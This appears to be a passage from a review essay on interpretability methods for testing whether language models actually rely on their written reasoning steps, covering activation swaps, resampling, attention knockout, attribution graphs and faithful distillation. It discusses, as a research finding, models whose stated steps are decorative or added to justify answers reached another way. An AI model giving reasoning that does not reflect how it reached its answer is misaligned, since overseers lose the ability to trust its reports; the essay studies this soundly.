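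A reasonable standard for reasoning therefore has three parts. The model computes an intermediate result, such as 3 × 12 = 36. Later steps use that result, so changing 36 to 40 inside the model changes the answer to 33. When a premise of the problem changes, the intermediate result and the answer change as they should. The model doesn't have to write 36 down, since an activation can hold it, but written steps (a chain of thought) are easier to test. A model can also use its intermediate result and still be wrong, for example by computing 3 × 12 as 38 and then answering 31.

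### Swapping a stated result

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, tested whether models use the results they write down. They gave two small Qwen3 models a list of invented facts and questions that required two to six successive lookups, with each result written out. They then changed one fact so that a step gave a different result, recorded the activations at the words stating that result, and copied them into the original run at the same step. The facts determine in advance what answer this interchange intervention should produce, and a swap counts as a success only if the model gives exactly that answer.

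In the four-billion-parameter model, 76.9% of swaps at the main layer tested produced the predicted answer, compared with 11.3% when the same activations went to a random position. Patching the fact itself in the prompt produced the predicted answer 83% of the time, so 76.9% is close to the most one could expect. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the swaps succeeded 54.8% of the time, falling from 68.4% with two lookups to 29.7% with six. These figures cover only runs with a correct answer in the right format, which for the smaller model were 120 of 250. On long problems, the smaller model could write correct steps and a correct answer, but swapping a new result into the steps usually did not change the answer as predicted.

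Editing the text of a step, a more common test, changed the larger model's answer to the predicted one 88.2% of the time. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how much models rely on their steps. But their patch changes the activations at only one layer, and the original result can still reach later words from the layers below. Some gap between the two tests would therefore appear even in a model that relied completely on its steps. Looking up invented facts is also simpler than mathematics, as they acknowledge.

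On ordinary mathematics problems, many of the steps a model writes seem to have little effect on its answer. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, slightly altered the numbers in one step at a time and measured the change in the model's confidence in its original answer. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too, then averaged the sizes of the two changes. The average was at most half a percentage point for about 35% of the steps that Kimi-K2.6, a large open model, wrote on the MATH problems.

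Zhao and colleagues call such steps decorative, which may be too strong. If someone changes "36" to "38" in the pencil solution, a model can still recover 36 from the 3 and 12 in the question. Its answer would then stay the same even if it had used the written 36 in the original run.

### Resampling a sentence or blocking attention to it

The simplest way to measure how one written step affects the rest is to delete it. But the model may then restate the missing idea a few lines later, or make mistakes because of a gap it would never have left itself. Resampling avoids the gap. The researcher cuts the text just before the step, lets the model write a different one and continue to the end, and compares the final answers. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) resamples repeatedly until the idea no longer reappears, which also shows how persistently the model returns to it.

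In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) compared resampling with two methods based on attention. Their main model was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They chose ten MATH problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The 20 solutions averaged 144 sentences each.

For resampling, they generated 100 continuations with each sentence $S_i$ and 100 without it, and discarded replacements that meant nearly the same thing. The importance of the sentence is the divergence between the two sets of answers:

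$$I(S_i)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\text{answer}\mid\text{a different sentence})\,\|\,P(\text{answer}\mid S_i)\big)$$

If the model always gives one of two answers, and it gives the right one 80% of the time with the sentence and 40% without it, the sentence's importance is about 0.38. The researchers used a similar comparison to estimate how each sentence changes the chance that a particular later sentence appears.

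The second method reads attention weights without changing anything. Some heads, which Bogdan and colleagues call receiver heads, concentrate on a few earlier sentences. A sentence's score is the average attention it receives from later sentences through these heads, leaving out its nearest neighbours. The third method applies attention knockout to a whole sentence, in every head and layer, and measures how much the model's predictions for each later sentence change. The three methods agreed weakly:

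| Comparison | Mean rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Attention received and effect under resampling | 0.22 |
| Attention received and effect of blocking | 0.19 |
| Effect of blocking and effect under resampling, for pairs of sentences | 0.20 |
| The same, for pairs fewer than five sentences apart | 0.34 |

With roughly bell-shaped scores, a correlation of 0.22 means the two measures order about 57% of sentence pairs the same way, compared with 50% by chance. Attention thus carries some information about which sentences matter, but ranking sentences by attention would often put them in the wrong order. The two interventions don't agree with each other much better. Resampling is noisy and includes effects that pass through other sentences, while blocking aims to isolate direct effects. The comparison also slightly favors attention, because attention's correlations use averages over many later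 sentences, which should be less noisy than scores for single pairs.

A sentence's position also affects its attention score. Competing with more predecessors for attention lowers a later sentence's score, but being closer to the sentences that follow raises it. Bogdan and colleagues found no sign that this invalidated their results, though they corrected for it only by leaving out the nearest neighbours.

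They also removed heads to test whether the receiver heads matter. On 32 problems, the intact model was right 64.1% of the time. Removing 512 of its 1,920 heads lowered accuracy to 27.7% when they were the strongest receiver heads and to 37.3% when they were mostly other heads from the same layers. With 256 heads removed, accuracy was 48.8% and 52.7% respectively, too close to tell apart. Receiver heads appear to matter more than average, but the difference was clear only when about a quarter of the heads were removed.

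Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt had larger effects on the answer than calculations did, and they received more attention from the receiver heads. This makes it harder to read a computation off the attention, because the intermediate results appear in the calculations. In one problem, the model has to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first gets 20 by counting four bits for each of the five digits. In the thirteenth sentence of its solution, the model proposes converting the number to decimal instead, which leads to 419,430 and the right answer, 19. That sentence had the highest resampling score in the solution.

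The calculations that follow score lower, even though the answer comes from them. Without the sentence stating that 16 to the fourth power is 65,536, the model will usually work out the same value again. Resampling finds the points where a solution could have gone another way, and a result can be essential to the answer without being such a point. Blocking attention also showed that, in the same solution, the early doubt about 20 bits affected the sentence that later reports 19, and the decimal value affected the sentences that recheck it.

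### Attribution from step to step

Resampling whole solutions is expensive, and it describes what a model tends to write more than the particular text a user has in front of them. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, keep the text fixed. They divide the question and solution into units such as sentences, delete one unit at a time, and measure how probable the model finds each of the later units. They then fit a linear model:

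$$\ell_t\approx c_t+\sum_{j<t}w_{j,t}\,m_j$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the average log probability of the tokens in unit $t$, $m_j$ is 1 if unit $j$ is present and 0 if it is missing, and $w_{j,t}$ is the importance of unit $j$ to unit $t$. If deleting "3 × 12 = 36" lowers the average log probability of "36 − 7 = 29" from −0.2 to −1.5, the importance of the first step to the second is 1.3.

To evaluate the scores, the researchers deleted the units that each method ranked highest, up to 20% of them, and measured how far the log probability of the later text fell. A larger fall means a better ranking. These are some of the results on GSM8K:

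| Method of ranking earlier units | Llama 8B distilled from DeepSeek | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion with the linear model | 231.0 | 166.6 |
| Blocking attention, as in *Thought Anchors* | 195.6 | 161.3 |
| Asking a 120-billion-parameter model, with an example | 135.8 | 72.1 |
| Setting attention to zero in one layer | 107.1 | 58.3 |

Across four models and five datasets, deletion beat the blocking method in every case but one, a near tie on logic puzzles. Deletion had an advantage because the evaluation also deletes text. The last row is more informative about attention maps. Its method removes a unit's attention weights in a single layer and passes the result to the output through a shortcut that skips later layers. Even with the best choice of layer, it found much less of the dependence between steps. The shortcut may be part of the reason, but a map of one layer evidently leaves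 out a lot.

Deletion can also miss dependence. If a solution states 36 twice, deleting either statement may change little, and a model that adds up the separate effects cannot represent the effect of deleting both. Because the later text stays fixed, the scores also don't show what the language model would have written instead. If deleting the earlier step lowers the probability of "36 − 7 = 29", that step mattered to the prediction, but the fall doesn't show that the language model would have subtracted correctly from a different product.

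Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, trace influence back to the question through all the steps in between. Many earlier methods counted only the direct influence of the question on the final answer. Pan, Liu and colleagues, in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, describe the resulting difficulty: intermediate steps absorb the credit, so it never gets back to the original input. Walker and Ewetz start from any method that scores how much each earlier sentence affects a later one. They set negative scores to zero and scale the rest so that the influences on each generated sentence add up to 1. If $A$ is the table of these direct influences and $I$ is the identity matrix, the total influence is

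$$Y=A+A^2+A^3+\cdots=A(I-A)^{-1}$$

The first term counts direct links, the second counts paths through one intermediate sentence, and so on. In the pencil problem, suppose the step that computes 36 gets 0.9 of its influence from the sentence about boxes and 0.1 from the sentence about giving pencils away. The final step gets 0.1 directly from the sentence about boxes, 0.4 directly from the sentence about giving pencils away, and 0.5 from the step that computes 36. The sentence about boxes has a total influence of $0.1+0.5\times0.9=0.55$ on the answer, though its direct influence is only 0.1. Attention rollout does a similar calculation across layers, whereas this method does it across the written text.

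Walker and Ewetz tested the method on arithmetic problems with irrelevant sentences added. Their coverage score is the share of relevant sentences that receive between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the credit. The score improved in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40% on average and 134% at most. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, coverage rose from 0.262 to 0.437 when the starting scores came from removing sentences, but only from 0.148 to 0.153 when they came from attention multiplied by integrated gradients.

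Coverage measures whether an explanation matches what we would expect from a model that reasons properly. If a model recalled 29 from the phrase about boxes, a faithful explanation would give that phrase nearly all the credit and get a low coverage score. A separate test of faithfulness removed prompt sentences in order of their credit and checked how quickly the original output became unlikely. The graph method did better in all 80 of the main comparisons, by an average of 11% on two datasets and 16% on the arithmetic problems.

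Walker and Ewetz present their graph as an abstraction and don't claim that it describes the model's internal computation. In the graph, the influences on every sentence must add up to 1, so a recalled answer has as much total support as a computed one, and total support can't be used to distinguish them.

### Students that cite their steps

*Towards Faithful Multi-step Reasoning through Fine-Grained Causal-aware Attribution Reasoning Distillation* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) builds the links between steps into distillation. In its method, FARD, the teacher's solutions cite the sources of each step, and the student learns to write solutions of the same kind. For the pencils, the last line might cite the line that computed 36. Training also uses the dependencies between steps to regularise which earlier steps the student attends to. This comes closer to reasoning than stepwise attention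 matching does, because its target is a relation between steps rather than a copy of the teacher's attention weights.

Chu and colleagues report that FARD outperforms ordinary distillation of written solutions on mathematics, and that its students do well on kinds of problems outside their training. Those results measure accuracy. They base their case for faithfulness on the method's design, arguing that citations make the steps easier to verify and that the trained attention makes the reasoning more consistent. A reader can catch mistakes by checking whether the cited line supports the next one. But this checks only the text, and a student could learn to add correct citations to answers it reached in another way.

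The student's attention isn't conclusive evidence of reasoning in steps either, because training rewards it for following the dependencies. A better test would replace the result in a cited step and check that the next step changes to the value that follows from the new result, then replace the result in an uncited step and check that the next step stays the same.

Other researchers train for that kind of response more directly. *Making Reasoning Matter* (2024) uses a counterfactual objective to teach a model to reason over its intermediate steps. *Causal Consistency Regularization* (2025) trains a model's answers to be sensitive to changes in its written reasoning, and reports faithfulness up to 70 percentage points higher than with standard methods. Sensitivity alone would not satisfy the third part of the standard, because a model could learn to give some different answer whenever its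 reasoning looked damaged. To satisfy it, the model has to answer 33 when 36 is swapped in, rather than just any number other than 29.

### Sharing a concept and relying on it

A student model could resemble a good reasoner internally without relying on what they share. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured resemblance and reliance separately within single models. Each model answered a question twice, once directly and once after writing out its reasoning. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a long list of features, most of them zero, and treated the active features as concepts. They measured how much the two runs' concepts overlapped at the point of answering. Then they removed the shared concepts from the direct run and recorded how much the probability of the answer fell.

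Across five models and four sets of questions, the two runs shared many concepts. Removing these shared concepts lowered the answer's probability almost as much as removing the same number of the most active concepts, while removing randomly chosen unshared concepts had almost no effect. However, the degree of overlap only weakly predicted the size of the effect. Among cases with above-median overlap, 54% had an above-median effect, a relative increase of only 8% over the base rate. Some of the concepts that affected the answer never appeared in the written reasoning.

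Attention matching, like the overlap score, provides evidence of a resemblance between two computations. The experiment suggests that a closer resemblance need not mean stronger reliance, although it compared features, not attention weights, in two runs of one model.

Even the causal half of the test does not show reasoning. Wang and colleagues used only questions to which the model gave the same answer with and without written reasoning. On those questions, the two runs could rely on the same concepts even if the answer was fixed from the start and the written reasoning only justified it. Testing whether the written steps affected the answer would require changing a step, as Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane did.

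### Attention maps with and without interventions

An attention map arguably can never show reasoning by itself, because it records one run on one text, and reasoning depends partly on what the model would have done with other numbers. The map also leaves out the arithmetic. It may show the final step drawing on 36 and 7, but the weights could be the same whether the model adds or subtracts them.

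In experiments, Zhao and colleagues took solutions in which a model ignored an altered step and still answered correctly, and tried to make it use the step. Multiplying the attention to that step by 100 in one layer made the answer wrong in 5% to 25% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. Adding a vector derived from the difference between steps that influenced the answer and steps that didn't made it wrong in 14% to 60%, and had the larger effect in eight of nine comparisons. The vector also raised attention to the step by an average of 193%. Raising attention alone therefore seldom made the model use a step, even though attention rose when the model did use one.

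The comparison puts attention at somewhat of a disadvantage, since scaling it affects one layer while an added vector carries through to the layers above. The test also counts any wrong answer as a success, even one that doesn't follow from the altered number. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that attending to a step amounts to using it.

The opposing view, which seems right within limits, is that a map can show reasoning once interventions have established what its weights mean, as they can for dependence on a token. Suppose swaps on many problems have shown that certain heads carry a stated total into the final calculation. If a new solution mentions 36 pencils and 20 pens, and those heads attend to the 36, a reader can predict that the answer will be 29, not 13, and can test the prediction by changing the 36. Collecting attention also takes much less compute than resampling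 thousands of solutions, which is why Bogdan and colleagues think receiver heads may be useful despite the weak correlations.

Attention shows which result the model has fetched. What the model does with that result depends largely on value vectors and feed-forward networks, so the operation has to be tested separately. If the problem is changed so that Priya finds 7 pencils instead of giving them away, a student that has learned only where to attend may attend to the right words and still answer 29.
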